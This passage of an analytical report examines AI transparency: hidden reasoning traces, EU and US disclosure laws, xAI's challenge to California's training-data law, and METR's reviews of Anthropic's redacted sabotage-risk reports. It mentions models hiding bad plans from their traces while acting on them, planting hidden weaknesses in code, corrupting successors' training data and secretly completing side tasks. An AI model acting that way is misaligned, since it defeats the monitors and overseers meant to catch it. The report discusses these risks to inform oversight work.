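One reply is that hidden traces may be more candid. If customers could read every trace, an embarrassing one would end up in the news, and the company would be tempted to train the model to write nicer ones. The model might then learn to leave a bad plan out of the trace and carry it out anyway. This is a serious concern, but the harm would come from the training, and a company can show traces without training on them. OpenAI itself has found that models struggle to control what they write in their traces, which suggests that showing the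 traces would not, by itself, make them much less candid.

A better reason not to show every trace to the public is that some contain hazardous information, which the August paper found even where the model's final answer had safely refused the request. But neither this nor the risk of embarrassment is a strong reason to deny access to a safety researcher who reads traces in confidence.

Another reply is that traces are worth less than they seem. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that R1 produced 30 pages of "pseudo-English" while solving a simple planning problem. He and his co-authors cite experiments in which models trained on false traces with correct answers solved problems as well as models trained on good traces. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so the trace need not describe the calculation that produced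 it. Kambhampati's cynical explanation for OpenAI's secrecy was that people would otherwise notice how incoherent the traces were.

This weakens the case for relying on a trace that looks innocent, but it does much less to discredit a trace containing a plan to cheat that the model then carries out. A monitor can make good use of such plans even if innocent-looking traces are nearly worthless as evidence.

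Doubts about reasoning traces are also a reason to let more people study them. In a forum discussion of OpenAI's monitoring research, *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, one commenter proposed testing whether a trace is "load-bearing", meaning the model needs it to reach its answer. A researcher could alter a step and see whether the answer changes, but only if the model's trace is visible and editable. Checking the trace against the model's internal computation would also require access to its activations.

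A developer could also show traces but make them less useful to copiers. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by slightly changing the probabilities from which the model picks each word. Users could still read the traces, but researchers would be studying text that the developer had deliberately distorted. Javaheri and colleagues also found that some defences that look effective at first fail after reinforcement learning.

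### What outsiders can see in late 2026

| Developer | What customers see | Where full traces are available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary | Its open-weight gpt-oss models |
| Anthropic | A summary at most, and on many models nothing unless the customer asks for it | For Claude 4 models, in rare cases, through the sales team |
| Google | A summary, as of Gemini 3 Pro | Removed from AI Studio in 2025 |
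| DeepSeek | The full trace, in R1 | Anyone can download and run R1 |

Anthropic now tells developers that the reasoning text they see is never the raw chain of thought. Claude Mythos Preview omits even a summary of it by default, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Outside researchers mostly see what customers see, though some evaluators read raw traces under agreements with AI companies.

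If someone edits an earlier part of a conversation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that followed and has to generate it again, which costs more and can make the answers worse. This blocks one way of extracting reasoning traces, but it also makes it harder for researchers to change one message while keeping everything else the same.

OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November 2026, explicitly forbid attempts to extract protected reasoning. They also forbid using OpenAI's models or their outputs to develop competing models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the rules apply even to people who do not train AI models. A researcher who extracted a reasoning trace only to check the accuracy of OpenAI's summary would therefore appear to break the rules.

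## Disclosure laws and their trade-secret exceptions, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, legislators in Europe and several American states have required AI developers to disclose information that many had been withholding. Most of these laws make some allowance for trade secrets. The allowance depends largely on whether the information goes to the public or to an official who must keep it confidential.

The main laws in force at the end of 2026 compare as follows.

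| Law | What it reaches | Who receives it | How it protects secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Technical documentation | Regulators, on request | Officials must keep it confidential |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | A summary of the training content | The public | The official template requires less detail about some sources |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The model itself | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Officials must keep what they learn confidential |
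| EU data protection law | An explanation of an automated decision | The person affected | A regulator or court decides what the company may withhold |
| California's AB 2013 | A summary of the training data | The public | No express exception |
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | The public, with some reports going only to the state | The developer may redact, with reasons |

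Only Article 92 gives anyone outside the company a right to examine a model. The other provisions concern documents.

### What European developers must write down

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Article 53, which sets its basic rules for general-purpose models, requires developers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, on request. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture and parameter count, its training methods, the origin of its data and the compute used to train it. The Act does not require developers to publish this information, nearly all of which OpenAI withheld from the public when it released GPT-4.

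Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open licence do not have to keep this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Companies that build a model into their own products receive less documentation, and Article 53 expressly protects trade secrets in this case. The public receives a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should be comprehensive in scope but need not be technically detailed, so that copyright owners can use it without the developer revealing its trade secrets.

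The Commission published a template for this summary in July 2025. For text collected from the web, a developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them, though small companies can list fewer. For commercially licensed data, it only has to confirm that it has such licences. A newspaper could therefore learn from the summary that a developer had copied its website, but the summary would not have to name a newspaper that sold the developer its archive. An illustrator with a small personal site would probably not learn whether it had been copied, because the site is unlikely to be among the listed domains.

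The template is even vaguer about the size of the training data. It offers three ranges for text, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. GPT-3, trained on 300 billion tokens, would fall in the same range as PaLM 2, reportedly trained on 3.6 trillion.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed on 2 September. OpenAI states there that its disclosures about the types and quantities of data apply to GPT-6 Astra and to every later release in the model's life cycle, so one summary may have to cover several versions.

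Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it. These duties make it hard for a developer to argue that giving the AI Office a document would end its secrecy. The article also refers to the exceptions in the EU trade secrets directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

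### The Commission's power to examine a model

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are insufficient to judge whether the developer is following the rules, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It must give the developer its reasons for requesting access and a deadline, and a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

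Article 92 allows the Commission to request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It does not mention weights, activations or gradients, and an evaluator could learn little about a language model from source code alone. "Further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to cover white-box access, but a developer could dispute whether a particular investigation needed it. The disagreement between Casper et al. and Cen and Alur would then become a legal one, and the Commission would have to justify anything beyond black-box testing.

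The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 but does not appear to have announced an evaluation by early December. The amendments it proposed in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, and were not aimed at the confidentiality rules.

### Trade secrets and explanations of automated decisions

A European court has meanwhile limited trade secrecy for companies that score people. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. When she asked for it, the agency cited its trade secrets.

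In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. The court thought a complex formula would not meet this duty, but that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If, say, two more years at the same address would have earned her the contract, she could check the address record and dispute it.

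A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. This procedure would have helped Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge knew no more than he did about how COMPAS worked.

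Companies can probably comply with the ruling even for complicated models, because they can change one input, rerun the model and report what happens without understanding the model's internals. But the ruling covers only significant automated decisions about individuals, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know what text a chatbot was trained on.

### California's training data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 (Civil Code section 3111) has required developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. The requirement covers both free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. The law firm Goodwin (2026) warns that the law may also apply to companies that materially modify someone else's model.

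The documentation must include a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, which can be a range
4. the types of data points
5. whether the data includes copyrighted or otherwise protected material, or is all in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
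7. whether they contain personal information
8. whether they contain aggregate information about consumers
9. how and why the developer cleaned or processed them
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated

The law exempts some systems for security, aircraft and national defence. It does not exempt small companies or open-weight models, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The law has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, and the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

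The phrase "high-level summary" does most of the work of protecting secrets, and the law does not define it.

### xAI's takings claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the deadline. In the complaint it called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day it posted a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, while arguing in court that full compliance would.

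The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* held in 1984 that trade secrets can be such property. To decide whether a disclosure rule takes a trade secret, the Supreme Court considered the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations". The last factor decided the case because Monsanto had a statutory guarantee of secrecy for only part of its data.

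For xAI, the test depends partly on dates. xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, and California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. When xAI built that model, no California law required it to describe the training data. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks AB 2013's retroactive reach could therefore strengthen the claim. The claim is weaker for Grok 4, which came out ten months after the law passed. xAI therefore had the best reason to expect to keep its oldest secrets, which may be worth the least to a competitor.

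*Monsanto* is also an imperfect guide, because Monsanto gave its data to an agency in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, while xAI made no such exchange with California. A closer precedent may be *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. The decision helps xAI, though a full ingredient list is much more useful to a rival than a high-level summary.

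On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction that would have stopped California from enforcing its AI training data law against the company while the case continued. To get the injunction, xAI had to show that it was likely to win. The judge found its claims too general to show that it had a trade secret at all, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI accepted that many AI companies use overlapping datasets and argued that the differences matter to competition, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it had a distinctive way of cleaning them. The judge accepted that "hypothetically, datasets and details about them could be trade secrets", in a passage that Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes.

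Courts can accept evidence under seal, so xAI could have given the judge details of its trade secrets without showing them to its rivals. It can still do so if the case goes further. The decision shows a weakness in how xAI argued its case, but leaves largely open whether a better-documented takings claim would succeed.

Such a claim might still not block the law, because the Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that a company normally cannot get an injunction against a taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards.

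### xAI's free-speech claim

xAI came closer to winning on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. How hard a judge looks at a compulsory disclosure depends on the kind of speech involved. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it, and most laws fail. For commercial speech, judges usually apply the intermediate test from a case called *Central Hudson*, which requires a substantial interest and a law no more extensive than necessary. A still more lenient test, from *Zauderer*, covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

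xAI asked for strict scrutiny. Judge Bernal agreed that a law requiring companies to inform the public directly, as opposed to reporting to the government, generally has to meet that standard, but there is an exception for commercial speech. He thought AB 2013 probably fell within it, because the summaries help people choose between competing AI products, and he applied *Central Hudson*. xAI had argued that no consumer could use information about datasets to evaluate a model. The judge thought this strained credulity. Yet he also found too little evidence to say whether the law demanded more than it needed to, and wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A possibility was not enough for an injunction.

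xAI also argued that the law was too vague because it does not define words such as "dataset". The judge noted that xAI had used that word throughout its own complaint and appeared to understand it.

California's two main defences are in tension, because a more general summary is less likely to reveal a trade secret but also gives consumers less information. If a summary said only that the data came from the internet, the takings claim would fail, but it would be hard to explain what interest the law serves. xAI has a similar problem, because it argues that the information is useless to customers but valuable to rivals. Its position is easier to defend, since a rival's engineers can do more with a hint about data sources than most customers can. In its reply on appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

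The case is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard arguments on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI had found no published decision as of 28 November. The appeal concerns only the temporary injunction, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case, so the constitutional questions are still open and developers have to comply with the law in the meantime.

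The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that judges should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about a product. Sokhansanj warns that if xAI's narrower reading of the First Amendment prevailed, it would call into question other AI transparency laws, as well as financial and environmental disclosure rules.

### The summaries the companies posted

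The first summaries give xAI little support, because its competitors complied without revealing much. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* groups the data for all its systems into public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It gives the size as trillions of tokens, and OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018. In 2020, when no law required it, OpenAI named five datasets for GPT-3 and gave each one's share of the training mix.

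Anthropic's summary is also general, though Sokhansanj thought OpenAI's particularly so. PYMNTS reported in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that both companies stopped well short of describing individual datasets. Although xAI sued and the other two companies did not, its summary is roughly similar to theirs, naming broad groups that include public internet data and material from third parties.

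If the attorney general accepts these summaries, xAI will have to explain why complying would harm it more than it harmed OpenAI. If he demands more detail, xAI's takings claim will be stronger, but the law will also be more useful to consumers. Goodwin expects smaller developers to copy the large ones' approach, so vague summaries will probably become standard unless the state objects soon.

An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok learned from a particular drawing may find a possible source and a range of dates to investigate in the summaries, but the law does not require a searchable list of works. The summaries are also of little help to someone studying a model's behaviour, because knowing that a model learned from "public data" does not explain any particular mistake.

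### Redaction under California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, deals with catastrophic risks and has an explicit exception for trade secrets. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage these risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them.

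A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

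These conditions improve on the usual practice of omitting material without notice, because a reader can see that a passage is missing and whether the company cites competition or security as the reason. The one-sentence explanation in OpenAI's GPT-4 report would not be enough to justify a redaction under SB 53, at least if the state enforced the rule strictly. Because the developer must keep the original for five years, an investigator could later compare the stated reason with the redacted passage. But the statute does not require anyone to make that comparison, and the developer does not have to send the original to the state.

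The rule also has a gap, because it applies only to redactions. A developer must explain why it removed a paragraph from the published copy of a risk assessment, but it can avoid this by writing a vaguer summary in the first place. SB 53 calls for summaries of test results and does not require the parameter count, the training compute or a list of data sources, so a company can often keep those secret without redacting anything.

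Large developers regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and SB 53 exempts these summaries from public records requests. Sokhansanj describes the law's protections as a "safety valve" that reduces the risk of takings claims but also somewhat reduces transparency. AB 2013 has no similar protections, which helps explain why xAI challenged it first.

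SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below the Californian threshold, so SB 53 would not require a report for them. Vladimir Nesov's revised guess would put the Claude Opus 4 series between the two thresholds.

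The threshold also makes it hard to prove that the law applies to a particular model. The test is training compute, and if a company withholds that figure, outsiders can only estimate it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most such reports.

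The bill New York's legislature first passed in June 2025 treated secrecy differently from California's SB 53. A developer could have redacted trade secrets from the public copy of its safety protocol, but the attorney general and other state officials could have requested a copy redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

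Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. California's legislature passed a bill with yearly audits, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

An audit can partly make up for redaction, because an auditor bound by confidentiality can read the redacted passages and judge whether the company had a good reason to remove them. The auditor can also use internal records to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but checking the quality of those tests may require running them again, perhaps with access to the weights. If audits are to go beyond reviewing records, Illinois will need to decide before the first ones how much access auditors will have.

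### Employees who report a danger

An employee who has read the unredacted original can still tell someone what it says. Developers contractually require staff to keep information confidential, and anyone who reveals a trade secret also risks a lawsuit. Several laws make exceptions for people who report wrongdoing.

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection is of limited use in AI, where an employee may believe a model is dangerous without believing the company has broken any law.

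SB 53 bars frontier developers from using contracts or policies to prevent certain employees from reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars retaliation against those employees for reporting. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the employee monthly updates on their response.

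SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. If an engineer who buys computing hardware for a developer overheard that the company had ignored a failed safety test and reported it, SB 53 would not protect the engineer. California's general whistleblower law would, if the engineer had reason to believe that the company had broken a law. An outside contractor who ran the test would not count as a covered employee under SB 53 either.

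New York's general whistleblower law covers more people, including former employees and independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2026. A person who meets the directive's conditions can lawfully disclose a trade secret in a report. The directive also allows public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. By contrast, SB 53 does not protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

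These laws let a company give a trade secret to an official without necessarily making it public. What the official then publishes is a separate decision, and governments also keep some of their own information secret.

### The US testing framework

In June 2026 a presidential order established a voluntary framework under which AI developers give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before release. The order also set up classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the threshold is secret. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the EU's public criteria for risky models.

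The White House's AI framework was supposed to contain rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure for the government's access to models, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). It was also supposed to cover the "trusted partners" that could use a model early. The White House finished the framework around the start of August and did not plan to publish it. Companies not invited to its briefings still did not know what it contained, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

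Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles anyone to federal records unless an exemption applies. It also asked for the legal authority behind the framework, participants' names, and the terms of a related clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE. It received no documents and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review and Congress might have to decide by the end of September whether to renew legal protections that the government said GOLD EAGLE needed.

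The government produced 132 pages in mid-September. The AI critic Gary Marcus obtained them and judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important records. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of them.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the refusal letter and its index, which lists each withheld record and the exemptions claimed for it.

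| Record | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and privileges for government deliberation and advice |
| A draft of the presidential order, dated 24 May | 7 | Privileges for government deliberation and advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 Act, and confidential commercial information |

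The government therefore claimed commercial confidentiality for the partners' names, which it said came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. It did not claim confidentiality for the framework or argue that publishing the rules would cause a developer to lose a trade secret.

The government has a fairly strong commercial ground for withholding the names. The exemption covers confidential business information as well as trade secrets, and since a 2019 Supreme Court decision the government has not had to show that disclosure would cause a company substantial competitive harm. Information generally qualifies if the company keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A customer list fits that description. But the emails also record public officials' decisions about which companies to clear for early access.

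The grounds for withholding the framework are easier to question. Axios noted that the presidential order classified the tests and the threshold but did not do the same for the framework. Officials could still have classified it later or written secret material into it. The deliberative process privilege normally protects the discussion before a decision, not the finished policy. The government also claimed the broader privilege that protects communications with the president. It cited only the withheld draft of the order as legal authority for the framework.

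Because of this secrecy, if the government announced that a model had passed its review, readers would not know what the company had been allowed to withhold from the testers. Developers that did not take part would also not know how well the government protects participants' secrets.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with developers. In August 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the department to ask why the centre had reportedly removed documents about those agreements and been blocked from publishing its assessments (Khanna, 2026).

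As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge can inspect withheld records in private and order the release of any part that no exemption covers. The government maintains that exemptions cover all 60 pages in full.

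## Redacted risk reports and evaluators working inside the companies, 2025 to 2026

While the US government did not publish its testing rules, much of what the public learned about risks inside AI companies came from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR studies how much AI models can do on their own and what could go wrong if they act against people's wishes. Anthropic in particular has shown it a great deal in confidence. At first, Anthropic redacted its own risk reports, and METR told the public whether the redactions were justified. By November 2026, Anthropic was removing evidence from a report METR had written.

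### Four criteria for judging a redaction

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a trial report on the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, would contribute to a later catastrophe. The model might, for example, plant a hidden weakness in code or corrupt its successors' training data. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low. It gave METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked for public comment on the difference.

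METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the redactions on four criteria:

1. Scope: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
2. Justification: whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gave in public.
3. Balance: whether the redactions are a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
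4. Materiality: whether any redacted passage bears on METR's disagreements with the company's claims.

The materiality of the redacted information matters most to a reader, because even a short, honestly labelled and commercially reasonable redaction can remove the one fact on which a conclusion depends.

In the trial report, Anthropic redacted fairly short passages about how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how one generation differs from the next and how its internal research was going. It marked every redaction in place and gave two reasons for them, preventing misuse and protecting commercially sensitive information. METR agreed that these reasons applied. It thought publishing the passages would have added little to transparency or safety and might have done some harm.

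Only one group of redactions was material. METR needed to know whether Opus 4 could be dramatically more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model whose behaviour people already knew fairly well. Anthropic gave it an estimate of the increase in effective compute (actual compute times efficiency). If effective compute had tripled, the new model would probably resemble the old one, but if it had grown a hundredfold, experience with the old model would be much weaker evidence about the new one. A competitor would also want this estimate, because it shows how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving and its budget is growing.

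METR accepted that Anthropic should withhold the estimate but advised it to summarise what it had redacted. The final version disclosed that METR had received the estimate and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR then agreed that the low risk extended to Opus 4.1, and said that it based this on redacted information, which readers could not check.

The confidential exchange also seems to have improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR explains that Anthropic had dealt with many of its objections by then. Outsiders can't compare the drafts, so they can't tell how many objections Anthropic answered by changing its report and how many it answered privately.

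### The Claude Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its assessment in March 2026. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic had redacted five passages, each with a footnote. It labelled four of them "intellectual property protection" and one "public safety reasons". METR thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little downside. The redacted information did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

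METR corrected two of the labels. One of the four "intellectual property" passages contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. Anthropic had used the name of a legal right for something it had only a business reason to keep private, though METR was not applying the legal test for a trade secret. The passage labeled as public safety also concerned operational security, meaning the protection of the company's own systems. Such corrections are useful because readers can't see the redacted passages to check the labels themselves.

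Some of the information that did affect METR's views was never in the report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. It disclosed, for instance, that an automated search for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. Staff had then done a basic check of those tasks by hand, which largely reassured METR.

Anthropic also admitted that its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could secretly complete a suspicious side task had methodological problems, and that the published score probably overstated the model's performance. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to do this, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected mistakes.

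Nobody had marked these facts as redactions because the report had never included them. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included them. California's SB 53 has the same gap. The five marked redactions mattered less than some of the omissions, which the public learned about only because METR was free to mention them.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It said that part of its confidence came from the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that anyone could assess.

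### Reports with nothing to redact

METR's next review covered a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D). METR had no specific redactions to assess this time, but it still relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, results from monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the questions from a staff survey. METR also drew on the five redacted passages it had read for the March review.

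On 8 May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the risk report was not enough to establish that the risk was very low. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

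A document can therefore pass all four redaction criteria and still give readers too little information to judge it. METR rates that separately, under "adequacy of information". It also published two versions of the May review because Anthropic was planning to revise its report in response. METR recommended the version about the original text, since the revision might otherwise have hidden how weak the first argument was.

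The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Outsiders who can use only a company's public products can't study such agents, so METR depended on the four companies' cooperation. The companies have also given METR access to their models and free tokens for its research, as METR acknowledges on its website.

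METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. This turns the materiality criterion into a guarantee that METR has marked any place where important evidence is missing, though it doesn't tell readers how much each company removed.

### Negotiations over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Two people told Reuters that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026).

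The companies were then preparing for embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. The companies feared that these evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of Reuters' sources said the parties had discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and forbidding anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

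The second measure addresses the worry about auditors who examine one developer's model and then a rival's, at least while the first job lasts. The first measure is harder to defend because an employee will be less willing to tell an evaluator about an ignored warning while a colleague takes notes.

Another person with experience of such negotiations told Reuters that the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The effective compute of Opus 4 was an example, but METR and Anthropic found a compromise because one estimate was enough and METR could say that it had seen the estimate.

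The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable even if every evaluator is honest, because a small non-profit that holds secrets from several leading developers, as METR does, is an attractive target. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May others probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. After an investigation, METR (2026) believed that neither group had reached sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

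On 15 October Anthropic announced its terms for independent evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead let evaluators see this information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Under its terms, evaluators should not hold shares in the company.

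Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

Under the publication rules quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. These include customer data, privileged legal communications and information about the architecture of its models. METR may describe the redactions and say publicly whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information.

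METR's right to criticise redactions is valuable because it lets the evaluator complain without breaking its contract. The promise not to veto a report offers less protection than it seems to, because a company can still redact the evidence. Much therefore depends on how narrow the categories of permitted redactions are.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners also keep most of what they see confidential, but they report to an authority that can order the bank to change. METR's only power is to publish its findings, and each redaction limits that power.

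### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the result of its deepest investigation so far, into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

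*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. In Casper and colleagues' terms, METR had extensive outside-the-box access but no black-box or white-box access to those models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, though it gave METR more than METR had expected.

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many tests into one score. Because the date on which most employees gained access to each model was available, METR could put models the company never released on the same timeline as public ones. The acceleration is then a ratio:

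acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year from March 2024 to October 2025

METR's best estimate was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounted only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

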